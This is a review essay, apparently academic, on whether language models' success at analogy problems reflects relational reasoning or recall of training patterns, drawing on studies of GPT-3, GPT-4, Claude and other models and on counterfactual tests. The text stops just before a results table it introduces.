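# Do In-Context Learning and Model Scale Produce Relational Reasoning, or Recall of Training Patterns?

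## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it only to predict the next piece, using websites, digitised books and other large collections of text. Although nobody had built them for this, models trained this way turned out to solve problems that psychologists use to study human reasoning, including analogies and puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples.

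Researchers disagree about why in-context learning works. Some think the models have acquired some ability at relational reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from how items relate to each other, whatever the items are. Others think the models reuse memorised distributional patterns, which are regularities in the training text that yield the right answer without the model working out the relation. A single right answer is consistent with both views. A test can distinguish them only where they predict different answers, so each view needs a more exact statement than "reasoning" or "recall".

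### Relations and analogies

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) drew the distinctions that most later work uses. An attribute belongs to one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation holds between two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". Some relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. To understand "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system", a listener matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet, then ignores the attributes and applies the relations to the atom. The listener concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. The domain that supplies the relations is called the source, and the one that receives them is called the target.

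An analogy carries over only some relations. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by a preference for relations that form a connected system, which she calls systematicity. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit constrain one another, while temperature is not part of that system. She also uses arithmetic to show how little the objects themselves matter: 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, though 3 is far more like 2 than like 200. When objects look alike but share no relations, as with a sunflower and the sun, she calls the comparison a mere appearance match. Sceptics suspect that language models do something similar, repeating an old answer when a new problem looks like something in the training text.

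Two small puzzles recur in this literature. Douglas Hofstadter proposed the first kind, the letter-string analogy:

a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m. In Gentner's terms, i corresponds to a and l to d, the identities of the letters are dropped, and the relation carried over is the replacement of the last letter by its successor. But "replace the last letter with e" also fits the source, and gives i j k e. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) treat such literal answers as valid, if less conceptual, in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*. Strictly, then, such a puzzle has no single correct answer, and whoever scores it has to decide which answer shows abstraction.

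The second puzzle does without the alphabet. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave an open model, Llama3-70B, prompts of this form (the words here are only an illustration):

lamp river lamp
stone cloud stone
fork window ?

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "fork". If the lines had been "lamp river river" and "stone cloud cloud", the rule would be ABB and the answer would be "window". Yang and colleagues drew the words at random from the model's vocabulary and never reused a word across examples within a prompt. The model completed 95% of 2,000 such prompts correctly. The only relation involved is sameness, so the task is much simpler than most analogies, and it is easy to say exactly what knowing the rule would mean.

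### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The simplest is a table of how often each token follows another. The entry on large language models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the development from such tables to present-day networks, which use adjustable numbers called weights instead. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. Much of the early evidence on analogy comes from OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. After this first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions or holds a conversation.

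Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, its internal activations, for each token position and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads do some of this updating. As Millière (2025) explains in *Transformers*, a head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each other token. The better the match, the more of that token's value the head adds to the result. In a model that predicts text from left to right, a head reads from positions up to the current one and writes to the current one, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Multilayer perceptrons, another type of component, then process the information within a position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares the heads to routers. In the puzzle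 above, something has to bring "fork" forward to the end of the line, and something has to register that the earlier lines repeated their first word and not their second. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, so there are many heads to examine.

In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. The two complete lines in the ABA prompt are demonstrations, and whatever the model takes from them exists only in its activations and is gone when the next prompt begins. A test with no demonstrations and no training aimed at the task is zero-shot. What counts as zero-shot is partly a convention. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) counts the letter-string puzzle as zero-shot, although it contains one worked transformation, because that transformation is part of the problem.

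### Three meanings of "emergent"

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning that it solved analogy problems without direct training on them. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined an emergent ability differently, as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They added that performance typically stays near chance up to some size and then jumps, and many readers took the jump to be the defining feature. So "emergent" can mean that an ability appears with scale, appears without direct training, or appears abruptly. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found that the literature often combines scale and abruptness in one meaning, while claims about analogical reasoning rest on the lack of explicit training.

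An ability can have one of these properties without the other. Wei and colleagues' list includes eight-digit addition by models that researchers had fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps. Writing them out helped only in models with about 40 million parameters (weights) or more, so the benefit depended on scale even though the training was direct. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that turns words into lists of numbers, shows the reverse. Its developers used analogies such as member:members::fact:facts to demonstrate what the lists had captured, although the method's objective did not include analogies and the system was tiny by present standards. Petersen and colleagues rightly call analogies of this type a poor test of reasoning, since anyone can complete "try:trying::zoop:?" without knowing what zooping is.

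Abruptness can occur without either of the other two. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch directly on the ABA/ABB task. In models with a small vocabulary, signs of rule-like processing rose sharply only after the models had begun to answer correctly and then trained for much longer. Each model's size stayed constant throughout.

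Krakauer and colleagues would use the word "emergent" more strictly. In physics, a fluid has emergent properties, even without any sudden change, because a few bulk quantities such as pressure predict its behaviour without reference to single molecules. A language model's ability would similarly be emergent if a compact internal description, above the level of individual weights, accounted for it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the same standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and point out that an abrupt rise in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

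The stricter sense of emergence comes closest to the dispute over reasoning and recall. The other three leave it open, because a larger model can store more text as well as compute more. Wei and colleagues mention better memorisation as one reason why some abilities might need a larger model. Recall from a big enough stock of remembered patterns could satisfy all three senses, since it could appear only in large models, without anyone training for it, and show up suddenly on a benchmark.

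### Four explanations of a right answer

Between replaying a remembered string and applying a rule to anything whatever, there is a range. Four points on it are worth keeping apart.

The answer could be **a stored item**, meaning that the training text contained this problem, or a near copy, with its answer. This is close to impossible for the ABA prompts. The prompt above has six freely chosen words, so even a pool of only 10,000 words would allow about 10²⁴ prompts. GPT-3's training text had more than 400 billion tokens, and even a text a thousand times longer could contain only a tiny fraction of those prompts. Storage is a real possibility for a b c d → a b c e, because that example and close variants have been in print for decades.

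The model may be using **a stored template with new fillers**. It has seen many lines of the same shape in training and learned that shape with slots in it. For an ABA template, English offers phrases such as "day by day" and "face to face". Such a template would work with some new words, but it should falter when the layout is unfamiliar or the fillers are of a kind that never occurred in those slots. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of exposure with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three problems of a kind may have to work out the fourth, but after ten thousand it can complete the next by familiarity. The paper distinguishes this "task contamination" from the cruder case in which the test items themselves are in the training data. This report uses "contamination" for both.

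**A word or position statistic** could happen to predict the answer and so work as a shortcut. If certain words mostly turned up as the repeated item in training, a model could favour those words and ignore the pattern. It could also always repeat the last word, which is right for every ABB prompt and wrong for every ABA prompt, so it would score 50% on equal numbers of each. Or it could find the previous occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Transformers commonly do this, but it fails here because "window" has not occurred before.

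A model that has learned **a rule that works on any filler** detects that the third item matches the first, and applies this relation to whatever the first item is now. The rule still works with new words, and with a new layout as long as the relation is still recognizable.

The following table sets out what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes one thing at a time in the ABA/ABB task.

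| Explanation | New words | New layout | Altered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored item | Fails | Fails | Fails once the item is gone |
| Stored template | Succeeds with familiar kinds of filler | Fails unless the new layout is familiar too | Fails once texts of that shape are gone |
| Word statistic | Fails if the words' usual roles change | Mostly succeeds | Answers follow whatever association the data contain |
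| Position statistic | Succeeds | Fails if items shift position or vary in length | Answers follow the positions common in training |
| Rule on any filler | Succeeds | Succeeds while the relation is legible | Survives the loss of particular words or pairings, given enough variety to learn the rule |

Li and Webb tested directly whether models relied on the word statistic. In some of their training sets, certain tokens appeared only in the A role and others only in the B role. They then swapped the roles at test. A model that had learned which token goes in which role would now answer incorrectly, while a model that had learned the rule would still answer correctly. They found both types of model, depending on how varied the training data were. The two types scored equally well on ordinary test items, which is a good reason not to infer a model's mechanism from its score.

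The line between a template and a rule is less clean than the table suggests. A template whose slots accept any word in any layout is the rule, so evidence for a rule always applies to a particular range of fillers and layouts. It would also be unfair to require a model to be completely unaffected by content, since people are affected by it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, lists among the hallmarks of human analogy that mapping is easier when the corresponding objects resemble each other. She also cites an experiment in which people had to argue from a film they knew. When the new situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used it, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. A slight drop in a model's accuracy with odd fillers is therefore compatible with human-like reasoning, but a collapse would count against it.

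Nwadike and colleagues use a similar hierarchy (memorisation, comprehension, reasoning) but define reasoning differently, as a search in which intermediate results determine the next step and when to stop. A transformer performs a fixed number of operations to produce one token, so they look for reasoning mainly in models that write out intermediate steps. Completing an ABA line would probably not meet their definition, but it does count as relational reasoning in this report, where the term concerns what an answer depends on and not how many steps it takes.

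### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Accuracy alone, even at the human level, rules out none of the four explanations. Comparisons with people are more informative when they cover errors as well as scores. If a model and a group of students find the same problems hard, the model is less likely to be recalling stored answers, though templates could still produce the same pattern of difficulty.

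A counterfactual variant keeps a problem's abstract rule but changes a familiar convention. Lewis and Mitchell, for example, used an alphabet in which b and u had traded places, so that u follows a. Success on such a problem is evidence against recall of a stored item and against reliance on habits tied to the ordinary alphabet. Failure is harder to interpret. Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that one of these variants also requires counting, which language models are known to do poorly, so a model might grasp the analogy and still give the wrong answer. Unpublished problems rule out recall of a stored item without introducing an unfamiliar convention, but a new problem can still have a familiar form, which a model could solve with a learned template.

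Experiments that alter the prompt show whether the model takes the relation from the demonstrations. If it does as well with scrambled demonstrations as with intact ones, the answer must come from somewhere else, most likely from training. Comparisons across model sizes show at what size an ability appears, but they don't rule out any of the four explanations. Searches of the training text give direct evidence about stored items and the supply of templates, but they require access to the text, which most commercial developers keep private.

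Looking inside a model helps test whether it uses statistics or rules. In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's internal activity and measure how its answer changes. Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word stood in the same place but played role A in one and role B in the other, then copied activations from one prompt into the other. If the answer switches to the one the other rule would give, the copied activity carried the word's role and not merely the word, which a stored item or a word statistic would not predict. Small models trained from scratch allow the tightest control, because the experimenter decides which items, templates and statistics are in the training data and can remove or reverse any of them. Researchers can then determine almost completely what such a model learned, but they must still infer whether a model trained on the web learned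 the same thing.

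## Comparisons between models and people on analogy problems

Webb and colleagues opened the dispute with a study, published in its final version in 2023, that gave the same analogy problems to students and a language model. Most of the students attended the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The model was text-davinci-003, a variant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to respond to prompts. It did better than the average student on grids of digits and on letter strings, about as well or better on word analogies, and clearly worse on stories.

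### A matrix of digits

In Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid intelligence (the capacity to reason about new problems), a person studies a 3×3 grid of shapes and works out what belongs in the empty last cell. GPT-3 could not process images, so Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits and called the result the Digit Matrices. The grid below follows the same rules as one of their problems, with other digits:

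| First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|
| 4 8 6 | 7 8 1 | 2 8 9 |
| 7 3 9 | 2 3 6 | 4 3 1 |
| 2 5 1 | 4 5 9 | ? |

Each position within a cell follows its own rule. The middle digit stays the same along a row (8 8 8, then 3 3 3), so the missing one is 5. The left-hand digits in the first two rows are the same set in a different order (4 7 2, then 7 2 4). The third row has 2 and 4, so it needs 7. The right-hand digits follow the same rule with 6, 1 and 9, and the third row lacks 6. The answer is 7 5 6. In the original problem, four of the seven wrong options are cells copied from the grid, so repeating a whole cell gives a wrong answer.

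Other problems use either logic rules or progressions, in which digits rise or fall by 1 or 2. In one logic rule, each cell in one column contains every digit found in the other two cells of its row.

The students read instructions and saw one easy worked example. GPT-3's prompt contained only the grid, up to the opening bracket of the last cell. Each of the 40 students received one problem from each of 32 subtypes, and GPT-3 received 40 from each. The students typed an answer and then chose from eight options. The researchers determined GPT-3's choice by appending each option to the grid and taking the one with the highest average log probability.

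| Task | Students | Odds ratio, model against students (95% interval) | Correlation of accuracy across subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit Matrices, written answer | 40 | 1.88 (1.21–2.91) | 0.39 |
| Digit Matrices, multiple choice | 40 | 6.27 (3.28–11.99) | |
| Letter strings | 57 | 1.76 (1.34–2.31) | 0.70 |
| Stories | 54 | 0.37 (0.21–0.63) | |

An odds ratio here is the model's odds of a right answer divided by the students' odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If students got 60% right, a ratio of 1.88 would put the model at about 74%, and a ratio of 6.27 would put it at about 90%. These ratios compare the model with the students' average, but some students beat the model on the matrices, and one answered every problem correctly.

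The correlation of 0.39 means the students' scores on the 32 subtypes account for about 15% of the variation in the model's scores. The students and the model both did worse when a two-rule problem included a progression, when a three-rule problem combined more distinct rules, and when the digits of a logic problem changed places within their cells. Webb and colleagues took these shared effects as characteristic of a human-like mapping process.

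The effects run in the same direction, but they are far larger in the model. A progression multiplied the students' odds of a right answer by 0.41 and GPT-3's by 0.07. Each additional distinct rule multiplied the odds by 0.61 for students and 0.25 for GPT-3, and moving the digits around multiplied them by 0.52 and 0.06. Part of the gap is probably statistical, since pooling people of different ability pulls an odds ratio towards 1. Still, the effect of moving the digits is some evidence against the view that GPT-3 solves these problems as people do. The logical relation is the same wherever the digits stand, so the steep fall suggests that some of GPT-3's success on the aligned problems depended on position.

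In a second experiment, 47 other students and GPT-3 worked through the matrices from easy to hard. Both now solved problems with five rules almost as well as simpler ones. Both also did worse on progressions that came right after problems with a reordered set of three digits, apparently because they mistook one rule for the other. The shared mistake is striking, but a model that merely continued the pattern of the preceding problems would also make it.

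### Letter strings, words and stories

For the letter-string problems, Webb and colleagues combined six transformations, such as replacing the last letter with its successor, with six ways of making the target differ from the source. The target might double every letter (i i j j k k l l), run backwards, use numbers, or have an x between its letters. GPT-3's lead over the students came mainly from problems with none of these changes. Each added change multiplied GPT-3's odds of success by 0.51 and the students' by 0.66, so their performance declined at more similar rates on these problems. The correlation of 0.70 covers the 41 of 252 problem subtypes for which GPT-3 and the students each had at least five answers.

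Some targets used words instead of letters. Given a b c → a b d and then "cold cool warm", a solver who carries over the successor relation answers "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on these problems, which is hard to explain by knowledge of the alphabet alone.

GPT-3's accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. It did best when the researchers put the strings in brackets below the line "Let's try to complete the pattern:". It did worse without that line, and also when the problem was written as an ordinary sentence. In both cases it stayed within one standard deviation of the students' average, and its accuracy still correlated with theirs (0.60 without the line, 0.76 for the sentence). All three formats require finding the same relation, so the drop in accuracy has some cause other than GPT-3 lacking the relevant rule.

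The word analogies came from four existing collections. A typical item is "love : hate :: rich : ?" with "poor" and "wealthy" as the options. GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on two collections, and beat the estimated average of high-school students on a third, which consists of questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. On the fourth, it did slightly worse than people and, like them, had more trouble when the two halves of the analogy were far apart in meaning.

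The stories test Gentner's systematicity, because the right choice depends on relations between relations. In one source story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk sees that he wants feathers and gives him some, and he promises not to shoot at hawks again. Two further stories, about a country that makes computers and its warlike neighbour, have much the same events as the source, but only the first has the same causes. In the first, the neighbour attacks and fails, buys computers, and promises peace. In the second, the country sells the computers to secure a promise of peace, and the neighbour attacks anyway.

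Students chose the right story about 85% of the time and GPT-3 about 67%. When the characters and settings differed from those in the source story, GPT-3 did not choose the right story significantly more often than chance (p = 0.065). GPT-4 did much better and was nearly perfect on stories with similar characters. Even so, the only task in the set that depended on causal structure was also the only one on which GPT-3 did worse than students.

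### What the result can be credited to

Webb and colleagues created the Digit Matrices for their experiment, so GPT-3 could not have memorized them. Their further claim, that GPT-3's training data contained no problems of this type, is less convincing. The format is new, but training text is full of the patterns it combines: sequences that go up by two, tables with a repeated value, and lists that contain the same items in a different order. A model that had learned a template for each pattern, and could apply one to each digit position, would complete the grid above.

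The supplement to Webb and colleagues' paper compares four variants of GPT-3. OpenAI trained the original, davinci, only to predict web text. It then trained davinci on public computer code to get code-davinci-002, fine-tuned that on sample prompts and responses to get text-davinci-002, and used human ratings to train that further into text-davinci-003. The code-trained variant did well on matrices and letter strings but scored near chance on word analogies, where davinci had done relatively well. Webb and colleagues think the code training explains this pattern, since code has the same simple characters and regular structure as the matrices.

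If these findings are right, a model's training data strongly affects its scores on analogy problems. The model may have learned a stock of templates from code, or training on code may have strengthened a general ability to handle relations. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

The model variants differ in training but not in size, so size cannot explain the differences between them. The main results come from a single fine-tuned model, and they support calling the ability "emergent" only in the sense that nobody trained it directly. GPT-4's better score on the stories may be partly due to its size, as Webb and colleagues suggest, but OpenAI has published very little about how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.

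Another test used a problem whose solution was certainly in print. A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do so would also harm the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 could name the journal and year of the classic experiment that used this problem, yet it did not give the solution when shown the problem alone. It gave the solution after first reading a story about a general who splits up his army to take a fortress. When two irrelevant stories were added, GPT-3 missed the solution again until a prompt told it to consider the earlier stories. People tend to behave the same way. These were single conversations rather than a measured experiment, but they suggest that a model can have read about an analogy and still fail to use it.

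OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in 2024, so nobody can rerun the original tests on it. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, repeated three of the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used the original matrices and letter strings but a larger set of stories. The effects on the matrices and stories were again statistically significant and in the same direction, but Mixtral did not surpass the human baseline on letter strings.

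Mixtral has about 47 billion weights and GPT-3 has 175 billion, so a model can succeed on the matrices without being as large as GPT-3. The letter-string result is less robust, which is unsurprising because GPT-3's lead there was moderate and shrank when the prompt changed.

### Problems that mix words with symbols

Letter strings and matrices hand the solver the features that matter. In most real analogies a person has to work out which of many features are relevant, and Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, designed problems that require this. One shows words paired with strings of symbols:

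| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| horse | \* \* \* \* |
| ant | ! ! ! ! ! ! |
| chicken | ! ! |
| dog | \* \* \* \* |
| human | ? |

The number of symbols matches the number of legs, and asterisks mark mammals, so the answer for "human" is two asterisks. A solver can't tell from the word "human" alone that the features to use are leg count and being a mammal.

Musker and colleagues tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and several models. Each person and model answered four questions in a row and was given the right answer after each one. The earlier questions and answers stayed in the models' prompts. The researchers report matches to a reference answer instead of accuracy because, they argue, an analogy can have more than one defensible completion.

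Their first set of problems used relations between words. For example, if "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus (from Anthropic) and Llama-405B (from Meta) did not score significantly below people. This does not show that they did equally well, because only 18 people took this version and the models' estimated odds of matching the reference answer were roughly half of people's. Older and smaller models did worse. GPT-3 matched the reference answer about half the time, and Pythia-12B never did.

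When a control condition removed the words and left only the symbols, people and GPT-4 still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time. A solver could therefore get the basic problems right by continuing the pattern C C C, c c c, C C, so a high score on them does not show that the solver related the words.

Musker and colleagues therefore built a version in which the words were indispensable:

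| Word | Symbols |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

A solver can infer from torso and shirt that a garment is written as the symbol for the body part it covers, repeated on either side of a #. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols would have four reasonable answers to choose from and a 25% chance of being right. People and Claude 3 answered correctly about 70% of the time, and GPT-4 and Llama-405B about 35%. The three models had scored nearly the same on the basic version, where continuing the symbols was enough.

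All three models also responded differently from people to two other changes. When the example lines appeared in a different order, people did as well as before, while the models' odds of matching fell to between a tenth and a fifth of people's. When unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace" replaced the meaningful ones, people mostly ignored them and scored about 15 percentage points lower than on the basic version. Claude 3 scored about 50 points lower and GPT-4 up to 60, although both could complete the symbols without any words.

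On the second set, which included the problem about legs and mammals, Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any condition. GPT-4 did better than people at tracking two non-numerical features at once (about 70% against 40%), but its score dropped to 20–30% when it had to produce the right number of symbols. It also failed a simpler counting test, so Musker and colleagues attribute the drop to trouble with counting rather than with analogy.

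These problems were very unlikely to be in any training text, and the code could be learned only from the examples in the prompt. Claude 3's results are therefore better evidence of relational reasoning than GPT-3's results on matrix problems. However, most conditions had only 14 to 18 human participants, and only one of the three models had an advantage on the hardest version.

### Word analogies and parallelograms

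Word analogies such as man : woman :: king : queen call for more caution, because a method with no reasoning in it can solve some of them. David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that the mind places concepts as points in a space, and that a relation is the step from one point to another. To complete a : b :: c : ?, one takes the step from a to b and repeats it from c:

d ≈ b − a + c

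The four points then form a parallelogram. If "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 4) and "king" at (6, 2), the formula gives (1, 4) − (1, 1) + (6, 2) = (6, 5). The answer is the word nearest to that point, ideally "queen".

Language technology revived the idea when researchers learned to compute such points from text. GloVe, a 2014 method of the same kind as Word2Vec, gives every word a vector of a few hundred numbers. It adjusts the vectors until the product of two of them approximates the logarithm of how often the words occur near each other, leaving aside a constant for each word. For any neighbouring word x, it follows that

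(b − a) · x ≈ log (how often b occurs near x ÷ how often a occurs near x)

The step from a to b therefore reflects which neighbours distinguish the two words. If "she" is eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", and eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", it contributes equally to the steps from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". When most other neighbours also contribute equally to both steps, woman − man ≈ queen − king, and the four words form an approximate parallelogram. The calculation uses only the distribution of words in text and never represents the idea of a female counterpart.

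In the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", with the first three words as a, b and c, the point b − a + c tends to lie closest to one of those three words. The method returns "queen" only because it excludes them. Simply choosing a word similar to c also solves many analogies, since a queen resembles a king in most respects.

Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, asked whether people's or models' answers fit this geometry better, and which answers people prefer. They gave 846 unfinished word analogies to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and compared the models' answers with answers people had given to the same items several years earlier. New participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation between c and d was to that between a and b.

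Raters slightly preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's answers. The largest advantage was 0.18 points, for GPT-5-mini. The models did better mostly because people gave a wider range of answers, including many weak ones. People's most common answers made up 64% of their total, compared with 85% for the models. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers from people and from each model, no model had a significant advantage and two did worse than people. Some of the models used a sampling setting that excluded improbable words, which narrowed their range of answers but should hardly affect which answer is most common.

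Models scored higher relative to people on items where their answers used rarer words and fitted the parallelogram better, as measured with GloVe vectors. Similarity to c was not associated with higher ratings and, if anything, was associated with lower ones. This held for the most common answers too. Yet the models do not appear to find answers by completing parallelograms internally. Liu and colleagues extracted word vectors from the activations of the four open models, and parallelogram alignment in those vectors predicted the ratings much less well than alignment in GloVe.

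Word statistics alone contain some, but only some, of what makes an analogy good. A good answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned about the relation. However, the parallelogram formula's first choice matched a model's answer just 6% of the time, or 13% after Liu and colleagues adjusted the vectors to strengthen the geometry. The formula's correlation with the ratings was also low, at 0.16 before the adjustment and 0.24 after. Distributional similarity may be enough for choosing between two options, as on the UCLA test, but the formula rarely reproduces what current models write when they are given no options.

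Liu and colleagues also argue that the models were probably not copying from training text, because most of the models' distinct answers were ones no participant had given. For example, the models' top answer to "beggar : poverty :: child : ?" was "innocence". This answer differs from the participants' but is little evidence against copying, since "child" and "innocence" must occur together very often in print.

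Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) tested the role of association more directly in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, using Dutch word analogies designed for children. Eight models performed at or above the children's level. The results changed when the researchers controlled for items that a solver could answer by association, and they concluded that the models relied heavily on association, as young children do. However, association did not fully explain the models' lead, and the models made different mistakes from the children.

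### What agreement with people reveals about process

A system that matches people's accuracy can do what the test asks under the test's conditions. The significance of a higher score depends on what went into the human average. In Liu and colleagues' results, the models' advantage came largely from people's stray answers. A group of undergraduates includes some who are tired or have misunderstood the instructions, and Webb and colleagues excluded three students from the matrices because their answers appeared random. A model could outscore the remaining students without having any ability that an attentive student lacks.

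Much of the agreement between models and people about which problems are hard comes from the problems themselves, since any solver has more chances to go wrong on a matrix with three rules than on a matrix with one. Liu and colleagues measured how closely people agree with each other by splitting their human answers into random halves, and found an average similarity of 0.898, while the closest model reached 0.825. Without a measure of agreement among people, it is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.39 between GPT-3 and students is low or about as high as the data allow.

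Differences between models and people also need careful interpretation. Musker and colleagues point out that researchers readily excuse human failures as lapses of attention or memory but treat a model's failures as proof that it lacks the ability. They want the same allowance made for models, and GPT-4's trouble with counting is a fair example of a failure that might deserve it. They also consider current models candidates for showing how analogy could work, but not how it does work in people.

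Models need not solve analogies the way people do, as long as their answers follow the relation when other things change. All three of the best models lost accuracy when the lines were reordered, even though the order doesn't affect how "square" relates to "rectangle" or how their symbols relate to each other. This result is more damaging to the case for relational reasoning than any gap in average scores.

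## Altered versions of the same problems

Besides reordering the lines of a prompt, researchers can write counterfactual variants, which keep a problem's rule but change a familiar convention. A model that relies on patterns learned from ordinary text then gets the wrong answer.

### Keeping the rule and changing the convention

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, set out the reasoning behind these counterfactual variants and applied it to eleven tasks. They treat a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an output y under a set of background conditions w. Most tests give the model a new x under the same w, but Wu and colleagues changed w.

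For addition problems, w includes the number base. In base 10, 46 + 37 is 83. In base 9, the highest digit is 8 and the second column from the right represents nines, so 6 + 7 makes one nine with 4 left over. The solver writes 4 and carries 1, then adds 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8, so the answer is 84. Adding columns and carrying works the same way in both bases. A model that has learned this procedure should do about as well in base 9, while a model that has stored sums from ordinary text will tend to answer 83.

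A model might also answer 83 because it did not understand the instruction about base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question with the same instruction and an answer that differs under the changed conditions. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. The number after 38, for example, is 40 in base 9 but 39 in base 10. If a model passes this check and still adds wrongly, it probably understood the instruction but could not carry it out.

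The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. Besides arithmetic, the tasks included judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and drawing logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense. The models usually did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the originals, even when they passed the comprehension check.

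The details of the arithmetic results suggest that the models rely on memory. All four did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so they probably appear more often in training text. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with its base 10 performance, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. However, memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models that did better on an ordinary task generally did better on its altered version, and the sums that were harder for GPT-4 in base 10 were also harder in other bases. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which fits these results better than either explanation alone.

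An acknowledged weakness of this method is that an altered problem can be harder as well as less familiar. Suppose a musician has to name the seventh note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. They might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A lower score could then reflect the extra step. Testing people on both versions helps, because if they do equally well on both, the altered version is at least not harder for everyone.

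### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied this method to the letter-string problems on which Webb and colleagues had found GPT-3 ahead of students. They told GPT-3 and a new group of students to use this alphabet:

| Places | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10 to 18 | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19 to 26 | u o p d i c s e |

One of their problems was:

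x y l k → x y l b; t n j r → ?

In the source, x, y and l stay the same and k becomes b. The fictional alphabet has w after k and b after w, so the last letter has moved forward two places. In the target, the last letter is r. After r come q and then a, so the answer is t n j a. Each of the likely wrong answers has a recognisable cause:

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| t n j a | Moves the last letter two places in the fictional alphabet |
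| t n j q | Uses the right alphabet but moves only one place, as most such puzzles require |
| t n j t | Moves two places in the ordinary alphabet (r, s, t) |
| t n j b | Copies the b from the source |

GPT-3 attempted 50 problems of each of six types, and 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington attempted 18 problems each. When problems combined the shuffled alphabet with two-place steps, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of them in four of the six types, while the students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 kept roughly its original accuracy on the other two types, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. Sorting, unlike deleting, requires the alphabet, so GPT-3 was probably not ignoring the list in the prompt. But for both types, every letter of the answer is already in the target, whereas the other four require the solver to find another letter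 in the alphabet.

Those figures combine two changes. In the first version of their response, Hodel and West tested the longer step by itself, on the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 30% on problems that extend a sequence and below 20% on problems that replace the first letter with an earlier one. The longer step alone therefore explains much of the drop. The ordinary alphabet must have appeared very often in GPT-3's training data, yet the model still had trouble with steps longer than one letter. With only the alphabet shuffled, GPT-3 did better than with both changes but worse than on the original problems.

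Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of their usual places, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols. They also combined these alphabets with up to three of the changes Webb and colleagues made to the target, such as doubled letters. They gave 263 people recruited online 14 problems each. The table shows accuracy over all alphabets, including the ordinary one.

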